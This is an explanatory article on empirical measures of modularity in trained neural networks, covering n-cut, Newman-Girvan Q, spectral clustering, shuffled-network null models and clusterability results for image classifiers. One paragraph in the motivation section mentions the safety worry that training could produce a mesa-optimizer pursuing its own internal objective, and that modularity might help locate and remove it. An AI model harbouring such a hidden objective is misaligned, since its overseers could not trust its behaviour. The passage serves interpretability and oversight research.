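# Empirical Measures of Modularity in Trained Neural Networks

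## What counts as a module in a neural network

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that work largely on their own. Engineers design it into machines and software, and biologists find it in metabolism, gene regulation and brains. Artificial neural networks usually aren't designed to be modular. People choose a network's overall shape, and an automatic training procedure then sets the strengths of its connections. Whether modules form during training anyway is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a module.

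### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron in such a network multiplies each number it receives from other neurons by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, its output is y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer's outputs are inputs to the next, and the last layer's outputs are the network's answer. Training usually starts from random weights. The standard method, gradient descent, runs examples through the network and expresses the error as a single number called the loss. It then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the cycle, often many thousands of times.

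Four kinds of network recur in research on modularity:

- In a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before.
- A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across an image, and each of the resulting maps is a channel.
- A recurrent network feeds its own activity back in at the next time step, so that it can carry information through a sequence.
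- A transformer, the design behind large language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with fully connected blocks that work on each position separately.

### Structure and function

The word "module" has two meanings in this research. In structural modularity, a module is a part of the network with strong connections inside it and weak connections to everything else, so researchers can identify it from the connections alone. In functional specialization, a module is a part that does one job the other parts do not do, and researchers look for it by recording activity or by intervening on the network.

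Groups defined by their connections can differ from groups defined by their function. In an insurance office with two floors, for example, clerks might talk all day to colleagues on their own floor and hardly ever to the other floor, while both floors handle the same mixture of car and house claims. A map of the conversations would show two clean groups, but sending one floor home for the day would slow both kinds of claim by half. Alternatively, car specialists and house specialists could be scattered over both floors and talk constantly with one another.

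Béna and Goodman (2021) separate the two senses in the same way in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. For the functional sense, they draw on a list of properties that goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A module carries out a sub-function, responds only to certain kinds of input, has restricted access to information outside itself, and can be damaged without stopping the other modules from working. These properties call for different tests, and a part of a network may pass one and fail another. When Béna and Goodman joined two small recurrent networks by sparse connections and trained the pair on a task about two digits, the sparse wiring did not in general make each half specialize in one digit. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* makes a related point, that deliberately building a network from modules does not guarantee that the modules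 will specialize.

A network's activity can also become modular faster than its weights do. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) tracked recurrent networks as they trained on a working-memory task. Groups with distinct activity appeared within the first 300 training steps, while the division in the weights developed more slowly. This timing comes only from the ten of the twenty runs that ended with a robust division, so it doesn't show what happened in the other ten.

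### Three choices behind every measure

Measuring modularity requires deciding which components of the network can make up a module, what counts as a connection between components or as a function, and what to compare the score with. Two groups that decide differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same network without either having made a mistake.

Neurons are the obvious candidates for the pieces. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a fully connected network as a weight graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as edge strengths. For convolutional networks, the nodes are channels. An algorithm then sorts the nodes into groups. Each group is a cluster, but showing that a cluster is a module in either sense requires further evidence.

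The pieces can also be single weights. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained one network on five arithmetic rules at once, silenced its weights one at a time, and recorded how much each rule's output changed. They counted the weights that most affected a rule's output as that rule's part. A neuron can then belong to several parts, because its connections may serve different rules.

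Researchers can also look for modules in subspaces, which are sets of directions in a layer's activity, instead of in individual components. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a network needs two unrelated quantities, a and b. If one neuron holds a + b and the other holds a − b, then switching off either neuron damages both quantities, and a search for specialized neurons finds none. But the sum of the two activities depends only on a, and their difference only on b, so removing the sum direction destroys a and leaves b intact. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue on these grounds that researchers have conflated the claim that single neurons are not specialized with the claim that the computation is not modular, when the first can be true without the second. However, the more ways a researcher can divide up the activity,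 the easier it is to find a division that looks modular. Saha and colleagues address this by ranking their methods from strict to permissive (reordering the neurons, rotating the space, applying a more general linear map). In their recurrent networks, they also test the subspaces they find by removing them and measuring the effect on data not used in the search.

Links also raise difficulties. In a weight graph, a link represents a trained weight, and Filan and colleagues state that their definition doesn't account for the data or the network's activity. This makes the measure general and quick to compute. However, a heavy edge may lead from a neuron that is almost never active, or two heavy edges may cancel each other out. Neither is visible in the graph, which contains only the absolute values of the weights.

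To measure function, researchers must choose a list of tasks. Shi and colleagues used five arithmetic rules. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. They took these domains from neuroscience because each relies on a distinct network in the human brain. A neural network might divide its work in ways that match no researcher's list, and such a division would be hard to detect with this type of study. Researchers must also decide what evidence shows that a part performs a task. The strictest common standard, which Saha and colleagues adopt from the study of brain injuries, is double dissociation: removing part A harms performance on task A but not task B, while removing part B does the reverse.

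A modularity score means very little without a comparison. In networks that Shi and colleagues trained without any pressure toward sparse connections, the part for each rule contained close to a quarter of the weights, but that number mostly reflects the extraction method, which kept the top 25 percent of weights by importance. Clustering the weight graph has a similar problem, because any unevenness in the weights lets an algorithm find some grouping that cuts mostly weak edges. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled copies, and test whether the real network divides more cleanly. This kind of randomized comparison is called a null model. Other studies compare a network with itself before training, or with networks that had different training. Han and colleagues ran their analysis on GPT-2, an older language model that could not do their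 reasoning tasks above chance. They found only a broad split between language and everything else, which makes it less likely that the finer divisions they found in other models simply reflect the vocabulary of the test questions.

### Why modules might form unasked

The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic argument for expecting complex systems to have parts in *The architecture of complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about a thousand pieces each. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces and combines them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each piece added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. By this argument, complex things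 that arise step by step will mostly have stable intermediate parts.

Simon called the resulting systems nearly decomposable, and his standard illustration is heat in a building. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. After a disturbance, the temperature evens out within each room in hours and across the whole building in days. If we write the rates of heat flow between cubicles as a matrix and group the cubicles by room, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes.

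Structural modularity is the same idea with weights in place of heat flows, though the analogy is imperfect. Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, thought Simon a little optimistic, because the connections between subsystems are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict in any general way. This is a reasonable objection for neural networks, where a nonlinear function follows every sum and a small input can switch a neuron from inactive to active.

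Simon's argument explains why parts would help, but not what would produce them in a network. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether modules are a by-product of pressure to keep connections few and short. The leading explanation at the time was that modules evolve when environments keep changing and pose the same subproblems in new combinations, but Clune and colleagues kept the environment fixed. They evolved populations of a thousand tiny networks, with at most 23 neurons each, to look at eight pixels and report whether a target pattern was present on both the left and the right side. They selected some populations for accuracy alone and others also for a low sum of squared connection lengths, though they applied this second criterion only a quarter of the time.

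After 25,000 generations, the median Q, a score for how far connections concentrate inside groups, was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. When the researchers split each network into its two best groups, the left and right inputs landed in different groups in 56 percent of runs with a cost and in none without one. The networks with a cost were also more accurate, and they adapted in a median of 3 generations when the task changed from "both sides" to "either side", compared with 65 for the others. A follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), reported that a connection cost also produced modules nested inside modules, which did not evolve without it.

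In the 2013 experiments, a search for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity found networks that performed perfectly across the whole range, so selection for accuracy alone did not favor modular networks. The connection cost also raised Q on an indivisible task, which required information from every pixel, though by less than on the divisible task. Some structural modularity can therefore result from a connection cost even when the modules don't do separate jobs.

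Gradient descent need not share any of these pressures. It adjusts all the weights together, so nothing corresponds to Hora's finished subassemblies. Training data usually come from one fixed mixture. Connections in a fully connected layer have no length, and a tiny weight takes as much computation as a large one. Many training recipes penalize the sum of the squared weights, which is known as L2 regularization or weight decay. This penalty resembles a connection cost but does not act like one, because the sum of squares stays the same under rotation, as Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) explain in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. A neuron with one input of weight 1 has a penalty of 1, and so does a neuron with two inputs of weight about 0.71, so L2 does not discourage mixing. A penalty on absolute values (L1) is 1 in the first case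 and about 1.41 in the second.

Qian and colleagues trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. The networks mixed the inputs in the early layers and unmixed them later. Adding noise of constant size did not change this. In the one-hidden-layer case they worked out, such noise is equivalent to an L2 penalty. When the noise instead grew with each neuron's activity, the connections formed four clean groups, though strong noise reduced accuracy somewhat.

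Other recent studies also found that modules emerge under gradient training with the right penalty. Shi and colleagues scored how concentrated the influence of important weights was on a single rule. In the deepest block of hidden-layer weights, the median score ended at 0.277 with no penalty and 0.883 with a strong L1 penalty. An L2 penalty of the same nominal strength had much less effect. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) examines agents that learn navigation games by trial and error. Separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement emerged as the researchers raised a connection-cost penalty, but past a certain level both the network's sparsity and the agent's score collapsed.

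Ordinary training can produce specialized neurons. Han and colleagues found clear specialization in six large language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, although nothing in the loss of such models penalizes active neurons. For each task, they selected the 0.1 percent of neurons that mattered most. On average, two tasks shared 12.9 percent of these neurons if they came from the same domain and 3.0 percent if they came from different domains. This is compatible with the results of Qian and colleagues, who studied connections in networks 32 neurons wide, because Han and colleagues studied what neurons do. The neurons for different domains lay side by side in the same layers. This type of specialization may not require a penalty on connections, even if cleanly separated wiring does.

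### Why researchers measure it

Most interest in modularity comes from wanting to understand what a trained network does. If a network has modules, an analyst can study each one separately and combine the results, which Filan and colleagues give as their own motive. This would work if the network were nearly decomposable, because the analyst could then summarize the rest of the network by its aggregate effect on the part under study. The parts would also have to be functional as well as structural, since a well-separated cluster with no distinct function gives the analyst little more than a smaller piece of the network to study. Simon also noted that complex systems without such parts may largely escape human observation and understanding, which would lead people to overestimate how common modules are.

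The other reason comes from AI safety. Some researchers worry that training could produce a mesa-optimizer, which is a network or part of a network that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. If one part could contain this search, people might be able to find that part and examine or remove it. Measures of modularity give evidence about whether trained networks have such parts.

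## Scoring a partition of the weight graph

Researchers score a network's structural modularity by dividing the nodes of its weight graph into groups and calculating how much edge weight runs between the groups. Filan and colleagues developed such a procedure for image classifiers. Its first version, in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), was for fully connected networks trained on small images.

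### From network to graph

The weight graph of a fully connected network includes the input pixels as nodes. Each nonzero weight between adjacent layers gives an undirected edge, whose strength is the weight's absolute value. The networks that Filan and colleagues trained on 28 × 28 images had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 10 outputs, so each graph has up to 1,818 nodes and about 400,000 edges. The researchers also pruned many of their networks by setting most of the weights to zero. This can leave a neuron with no connections, and they dropped such neurons before clustering.

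In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels and each connection is a small grid of weights, for example 3 × 3. The edge strength is the sum of the absolute values of those weights (the L1 norm of the grid). Filan and colleagues also tried the square root of the sum of squares and got similar results. Their graph includes only the hidden convolutional layers, not the input or the final fully connected layers.

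Many convolutional networks use batch normalization, which divides each channel's activity by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor γ. A weight's influence then depends on both numbers, so Filan and colleagues divide the weights by the running estimate of the standard deviation and multiply them by γ before building the graph.

The degree of a node is the total strength of its edges. The volume of a group of nodes X, written vol(X), is the sum of its members' degrees. An edge inside the group therefore counts twice, once for each end, and an edge that leaves the group counts once.

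### The normalized cut

The simplest score for a division would be the total weight of the edges between groups, but minimizing it rarely gives useful groups. As von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, points out, the smallest cut in many graphs just separates a single node from everything else. The normalized cut, or n-cut, avoids most such solutions by dividing each group's outgoing weight by the group's volume. If W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group X, the score for k groups is

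n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂, rest)/vol(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ).

A single neuron makes a poor group by this standard. All its edges leave, so it adds a full 1 to the sum. (Von Luxburg's tutorial prints the formula with an extra factor of ½, so scores from different works may not be on the same scale.)

Suppose a network has four input neurons and four hidden neurons, split into two groups of two inputs and two hidden neurons each. The weights are 0.9 within groups and 0.1 between them. Each neuron has two edges of 0.9 and two of 0.1, so its degree is 2.0 and each group has a volume of 8. Eight edges cross between the groups, with a total weight of 0.8, so the n-cut is 0.8/8 + 0.8/8 = 0.2. If every weight is 0.5 instead, the degrees and volumes stay the same, but the total weight of the crossing edges rises to 4.0 and the n-cut is 4/8 + 4/8 = 1.0.

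Filan and colleagues give the score a probabilistic interpretation. If we cut every edge in the middle, each of its two nodes keeps a stub with the edge's full weight. We then pick one of the k clusters uniformly at random, and one of its stubs with probability proportional to weight. The n-cut divided by k is the probability that this stub belongs to an edge leading out of the cluster. In the hand-worked example, this is 0.2/2 = 0.1.

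This reading also gives the n-cut to expect from a network without structure. Filan and colleagues mostly used 12 clusters. If the weights have no pattern and the clusters have equal volumes, a stub leads to another cluster 11 times out of 12, so the n-cut is near 11. An n-cut of 9 means that a quarter of the stubs stay inside their cluster instead of a twelfth, so a score far from zero can still reflect some structure.

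The figure of 11 is only approximate, because a clustering algorithm can use the layers themselves to find a lower n-cut. Take a network with no modular structure, in which six layers have the same total weight w between each neighboring pair, spread evenly over the edges. If we put the first three layers in one group and the last three in another, only the connections between the third and fourth layers cross the boundary. Each group has a volume of 5w and an outgoing weight of w, so the n-cut is 0.4, where a random division into halves would give 1.0. The effect is smaller with 12 clusters, where dividing each successive pair of layers into four equal clusters gives about 10.2 instead of 11. The untrained networks of Filan and colleagues scored between 10.2 and 10.4, though their layers were not equal in weight. The effect of depth may also be why two was the only number of clusters they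 tried at which their results differed.

### Finding the partition

The n-cut scores a division that somebody has already chosen. Finding the division with the lowest score is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast on large graphs. Filan and colleagues used an approximate method, normalized spectral clustering, which has four steps:

1. Form the Laplacian L = D − A. A is the table of edge strengths between all pairs of nodes, and D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Divide each row of L by the degree of its node to get the normalized Laplacian.
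2. Compute the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that the matrix multiplies by a constant (the eigenvalue) and otherwise leaves unchanged.
3. Treat each neuron's entries in these k lists as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
4. Group the resulting points with k-means. This algorithm places k centers, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two operations until the groups settle.

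This works because of a property of the Laplacian L. If each neuron i has a number fᵢ, then fᵀLf is the sum, over all edges, of the edge strength times the squared difference between the numbers at the edge's two ends. It is therefore small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. In the hand-worked example, if neurons in one group have the value +1 and those in the other −1, edges within groups contribute nothing and each of the eight crossing edges contributes 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. The total is 3.2, which equals the n-cut of 0.2 times the total volume of 16.

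Von Luxburg shows that the same relation holds for any division into two groups, provided the two values are chosen according to the groups' volumes. Minimizing the n-cut is therefore equivalent to finding the best list f with only two distinct values. The restriction to two values makes the problem hard. Without it, the best list is the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, which standard linear algebra can find. (The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and in a connected graph its eigenvector has the same number for every neuron, so it cannot separate them.) K-means then turns the continuous numbers back into separate groups.

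In the example, the second eigenvector is the list of +1s and −1s, its eigenvalue is 0.2, and k-means recovers the two groups without error. When all the weights are 0.5, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 1 and has six independent eigenvectors. The software picks one arbitrarily, and k-means still returns two groups, because spectral clustering always produces the number of clusters the user asks for, whether or not the graph has any.

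Spectral clustering does not always find the best partition. Von Luxburg stresses that there is no guarantee on how close its result is to the optimum, and gives the example of a graph shaped like a ladder with half its rungs missing. The best way to halve this graph is to cut the two side rails in the middle. A closely related version of spectral clustering instead splits the ladder lengthwise, through all the remaining rungs, and the error grows in proportion to the ladder's length. A network's reported n-cut is therefore an upper bound on its lowest possible n-cut. A high value may mean that the network has no clean division, or that the algorithm missed one.

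The outcome also depends on where k-means places its first centers. The usual remedy is to run it from several random starts and keep the best result. Filan and colleagues used 10 starts for most networks and 100 for large image classifiers, whose clusterings were less stable.

### Newman and Girvan's Q

The other common score, Q, comes from the study of social and biological networks. The physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan defined it as the share of edge weight that falls inside groups, minus the share that would fall inside them by chance. For a graph with total edge weight m,

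Q = Σ [ (weight inside group)/m − (vol(group)/2m)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups. The second term describes the null model. Cut every edge into two stubs again, and rejoin the stubs at random. Each node keeps its degree, but all other structure disappears. A group that owns a share s of the stubs then has a share s² of the edges entirely within it. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, explain the same term as a product of probabilities. If the edge strengths, scaled to sum to one, are the joint probabilities of a connection between two nodes, the null model treats the two ends as independent.

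In the hand-worked example, 7.2 of the total weight of 8 is inside groups, a share of 0.9. Each group has half the stubs, so the expected share is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If all weights are 0.5, the share inside groups is also 0.5, and Q is 0.

Q cannot reach 1 with a finite number of groups. If k groups of equal volume have no edges between them, all the weight is inside the groups, the expected share is k × (1/k)² = 1/k, and Q is 1 − 1/k. This maximum is 0.5 for two groups and about 0.92 for twelve, so a Q of 0.4 is close to the maximum for two groups but less than half the maximum for twelve. For k groups of equal volume, Q = (k − 1 − n-cut)/k, so either measure can be calculated from the other. This equation generally fails when the groups differ in volume. Researchers usually fix k for the n-cut, whereas a search for the highest Q also determines the number of groups.

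Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, propose a simpler score for a single weight matrix, which is the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters. Chance level for k equal clusters is 1/k. They wanted a quantity that gradient descent could optimize during training, and squaring penalizes large weights between clusters much more than small ones. It also makes a moderately clean division look almost perfect:

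| Score for a division into two equal groups | Weights 0.9 within, 0.1 across | All weights 0.5 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-cut | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share of squared weight inside | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first of Q's two well-known faults is that it misses small communities in large graphs. Merging two groups A and B raises Q whenever the weight between them exceeds vol(A) × vol(B)/2m, the amount that the null model predicts. As the rest of the graph grows, m grows too, and this threshold falls toward zero. For example, a ring might contain 30 clusters of five nodes, with a link of strength 1 between every pair of nodes in a cluster and a single such link between neighboring clusters. The 30 clusters are the obvious communities. Each has a volume of 22, and the total weight m is 330, so the null model predicts a weight of only 22 × 22/660 ≈ 0.73 between neighbors.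 The actual weight is 1, so merging neighbors raises Q, from 0.876 for the 30 clusters to 0.888 for 15 merged pairs.

Fortunato and Barthélemy found in *Resolution limit in community detection* that a group returned by this method is most likely to contain undetected smaller groups when it has about √(2L) internal links or fewer, where L is the number of links in the whole graph. The review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that nobody can tell in advance whether such a group is one community or several. This is a serious weakness when the goal is to find a small specialized part of a large network.

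Multiplying the null-model term by an adjustable resolution parameter changes which group sizes score best, with higher settings favoring smaller groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, showed that this doesn't solve the problem when communities vary widely in size, because low settings merge the small communities and high settings split the large ones. On their test graphs, no setting recovered communities that other methods detected easily.

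The second fault is that a search for high Q finds communities even in random graphs. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed this numerically and analytically in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. The null model gives the expected score of a division chosen in advance, but the search picks the best of very many divisions. Even the eight-neuron example allows 18 ways of forming two groups with two inputs and two hidden neurons each. Averaged over these 18, exactly half the weight falls inside groups, whatever the weights are. So unless all 18 tie, at least one division has more than half the weight inside groups, even if the weights are random. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for the best Q a search can find. The lowest n-cut has the same problem, so Filan and colleagues run the same search on shuffled copies of each network for comparison.

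The null model has another flaw when the graph is a neural network. It allows any stub to join any other, although neurons in the same layer, or in layers far apart, can never share an edge. In the unstructured six-layer network, the division into early and late layers has a Q of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which a reader could easily mistake for moderate modularity.

### Idle islands and rescaled neurons

When Filan and colleagues trained networks with L2 regularization, they occasionally got n-cuts near zero, which should mean almost perfect separation. The cause seemed to be very unbalanced clusterings, in which small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest of the network.

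The formula allows this because it compares a group's outgoing weight only with the group's own volume. Suppose two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge of strength 0.001, and all their other edges add up to 0.00001. They have hardly any influence on the network, but only about half a percent of their stub weight leads outside, so the pair counts as an excellent cluster. Eleven such pairs, with a twelfth cluster for all the remaining neurons, would give an n-cut of about 0.05. This number would not measure any structure among the remaining neurons, which do the network's computation. Researchers can easily check for completely disconnected pieces by counting the zero eigenvalues of the Laplacian, since there is one for each piece.

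Filan and colleagues retrained the affected networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they thought the low values did not reflect the bulk of the network. This is reasonable, but it means they selected their L2 networks partly by the score they were measuring. Removing the islands and clustering what remained would have avoided that.

A deeper problem is that networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type of neuron, can have different weight graphs and still give the same output for every input. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the sum by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. If we multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c, we change the weight graph but not the network's output.

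Suppose the hand-worked example also has four output neurons, two in each group, and every weight from a hidden neuron to an output neuron is 0.5. The first set of connections is well divided between the groups, and the second is not divided at all. The crossing weight is 0.8 + 4 = 4.8, each group's volume is 16, and the n-cut is 0.6. Rescaling all four hidden neurons changes the n-cut, even though the network still computes exactly the same function. With c = 10, the well-divided connections dominate the graph and the n-cut falls to 0.21. With c = 0.1, the undivided ones dominate and it rises to 0.99.

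The rescaling problem mattered most when Filan and colleagues trained networks to be clusterable. They added a term to the loss, called a regularizer, that penalized some of the smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. Gradient descent could have lowered this penalty by rescaling neurons, without making the network more modular. So after every training step, they went through the hidden layers in order and normalized each neuron. They computed the norm x of its incoming weights and bias (the square root of the sum of their squares), multiplied the incoming weights and bias by √2/x, and multiplied the outgoing weights by x/√2. This gives every hidden neuron an incoming norm of √2 and leaves the network's function unchanged. They chose √2 to keep the benefits of a standard method for initializing weights.

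If the biases are zero, the normalization gives all three versions of the example the same n-cut, 0.56. But the target norm is a convention. A target norm of 1 would have given 0.70, and nothing about the network's function makes either value the correct one. Filan and colleagues also describe this step only for the regularizer, so the n-cuts of their ordinarily trained networks depend on the scales that training happened to produce. Comparison with shuffled copies removes part of this dependence. Shuffling the weights within a layer preserves the layer's overall scale but not the differences in scale between neurons.

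### What the graph leaves out

Even with a fixed scale and a perfect search, the score depends only on the graph, which omits the signs of the weights. A neuron with weights of 0.9 and 0.9 adds its two inputs, and one with weights of 0.9 and −0.9 subtracts one input from the other, but both have the same edge weights in the graph.

The graph does not contain biases either. If a ReLU has ten inputs between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.9, and a bias of −10, its weighted sum is at most −1 after adding the bias, so it always outputs zero. With a bias of zero, it responds to almost any input. Both versions have the same edges and degree in the graph. Between these extremes, a ReLU passes on small changes in its input only while it is active, so a connection may matter for some images and not for others, which a single number per edge cannot represent.

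The weight graph also omits the training data. If a corner pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the gradient for its weights is always zero. Without weight decay or pruning, these weights keep their random initial values, yet they count toward the score like any others. To include the data, Golechha and colleagues built the graph from gradients, so that weights that change together during training tend to end up in the same cluster. Others build the graph from the neurons' activity instead of the weights.

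Lange and colleagues chose activity because they assume that structural modularity is useful only insofar as it supports distinct functions, and because distinct functions often have to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps to locate it in a cluttered scene. Two parts of a network that do different jobs may therefore need strong connections between them, which would give the network a high n-cut even though its parts are functionally specialized.

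## Comparing trained networks with shuffled ones

A network's n-cut depends on its depth, on how many of its weights are zero and on how unequal the others are, so a low n-cut alone doesn't show that training produced any structure. In *Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan, Hod and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with shuffled copies of itself. The group extended the comparison to more kinds of network in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). The two papers are still the main evidence on whether ordinary training makes weight graphs easier to divide.

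### How the test works

The researchers make a shuffled copy by randomly rearranging the entries within each of the trained network's weight matrices. The copy keeps the same weights in every layer, and so the same share of zeros and the same total weight between neighboring layers, but it loses the pattern of which neurons were strongly connected. The researchers then cluster the copy from scratch and record its n-cut. Reusing the trained network's clusters would give the copy an unfairly high n-cut, because the algorithm fitted those clusters to the trained weights. The researchers repeat the shuffling and clustering 50 to 320 times per network, depending on the experiment.

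The p-value is the probability that a random arrangement of the weights would divide at least as cleanly as the trained one. If r of the n shuffled copies have an n-cut as low as the trained network's, the usual estimate is (r + 1)/(n + 1). The eight-neuron example from the previous section is small enough to calculate the p-value exactly. Its 16 weights, eight of 0.9 and eight of 0.1, have 12,870 possible arrangements. Only 18 of these allow an n-cut as low as 0.2, so the true p-value is 0.14 percent. But 50 shuffles would usually include none of the 18, and the estimate would then be 1/51, or about 2 percent.

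A network cannot score below 0.02 with 50 shuffles, or below about 0.003 with 320, however cleanly it divides into modules. Filan and colleagues reported in 2020 that pruned networks were often more modular than about 99.7 percent of random ones, which is the highest rank possible when each network is compared with 320 shuffled copies.

Researchers also report a Z-score to show how far the trained network's n-cut is from the shuffled copies' average. The Z-score is the trained network's n-cut minus that average, divided by the copies' standard deviation. A score of −2 means that the trained network's n-cut is two standard deviations below the average. Converting a large Z-score into a probability requires assuming that the copies' n-cuts follow a bell curve, which they may not.

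### Results for image classifiers

The 2020 experiments trained fully connected networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles, here reduced to small gray images). Each network trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Over another 20 epochs (40 for CIFAR-10), pruning gradually set the smallest weights to zero until 90 percent of the weights were zero. Filan and colleagues pruned the networks because pressure to save connections is a plausible cause of sparse wiring in biology.

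They trained a second set of networks in the same way but with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons at every training step, in this case each with a probability of one half. Dropout is a standard way to stop a network from relying too heavily on details of its training examples. The researchers thought it might make networks less clusterable, because when a neuron can lose any of its inputs, training may favor spreading its weight over many of them.

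The 2021 paper added convolutional networks and L1 and L2 penalties. It mostly used 12 clusters, whereas the main 2020 experiments used four. The table gives averages over runs, except for ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Network and training | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | More clusterable than shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2020, fully connected, 4 clusters** | | | |
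| MNIST, pruning | 2.000 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 runs |
| Fashion-MNIST, pruning | 1.880 | 1.992 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, pruning | 2.06 | 2.001 | 1 of 10 |
| MNIST, dropout and pruning | 1.840 | 2.039 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout and pruning | 1.726 | 2.013 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 1.840 | 1.997 | 9 of 10 |
| **2021** | | | |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout and pruning (12 clusters) | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
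| Fully connected, MNIST, L1 and pruning (12 clusters) | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional networks | – | – | Mostly no effect |
| VGG (a deeper convolutional network), CIFAR-10 | – | – | Only with dropout and pruning |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.125 | 4.185 | Yes, like five other ImageNet models (p = 0.01 to 0.02) |

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, dropout made the fully connected networks more clusterable on all three datasets. It lowered test accuracy by at most about two and a half percentage points, and not at all on CIFAR-10. The 2020 paper left the reason as an open question. Qian and colleagues later found that noise that grew with a neuron's activity separated the connections into groups, which suggests a possible explanation. Dropout resembles such noise, since switching off a very active neuron disturbs the next layer more than switching off a less active one.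 This is only an analogy, because Qian and colleagues' networks had a task with four independent parts, and a digit classifier doesn't.

Without dropout, the results depended heavily on the dataset. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were harder to divide than every one of their 320 shuffled copies. These networks had a test accuracy of only about 42 percent, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the dropout networks were no more accurate and nine of the ten passed. The results also depended somewhat on the number of clusters. On MNIST without dropout, 7 of 10 networks passed with four clusters, and all 10 passed with seven or ten clusters.

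### Significant differences can be small

A network can have a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies and still be far from modular. With 12 clusters, an n-cut of 8.35 means that about 70 percent of the edge weight at a typical cluster's neurons leads out of the cluster, compared with 77 percent for the shuffled copies. All five runs showed this difference, but an analyst who studied one of these clusters alone would still ignore most of its edge weight.

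ResNet-50 is a more extreme case. Its n-cut is only about 1.4 percent lower than that of its shuffled copies, but the difference is many standard deviations. The network has millions of weights, so shuffling them gives almost the same n-cut every time. The standard deviation is therefore tiny, and even a trivial difference produces a large Z-score. The p-values of the six ImageNet models are even less informative about the size of the difference, because 0.01 and 0.02 are about the lowest values possible with 100 and 50 shuffles.

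Comparing trained networks with untrained ones can exaggerate how much modularity comes from the arrangement of the weights. Filan and colleagues clustered 200 randomly initialized networks into four groups, and all the n-cuts lay between 2.3 and 2.45. Pruned MNIST networks averaged 2.00, which looks like a substantial gain from training. However, their shuffled copies averaged 2.04, so almost all of the gain came from having fewer and more unequal weights. On Fashion-MNIST with dropout, the arrangement mattered much more, lowering the n-cut by about 0.29.

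Absolute and relative clusterability need to be kept separate. The absolute score measures how easily an analyst could divide a network into parts, whatever the cause. The relative score compares the network with shuffled copies to show whether training arranged the weights in a way that makes this easier. Pruning reliably improved the absolute score but improved the relative score only on some datasets.

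### What shuffling changes besides modules

A shuffled copy no longer performs its task, so the test compares a working network with broken ones. Any feature that a network needs to work can make its measured modularity higher or lower than that of the shuffled copies, even if the feature has nothing to do with modules.

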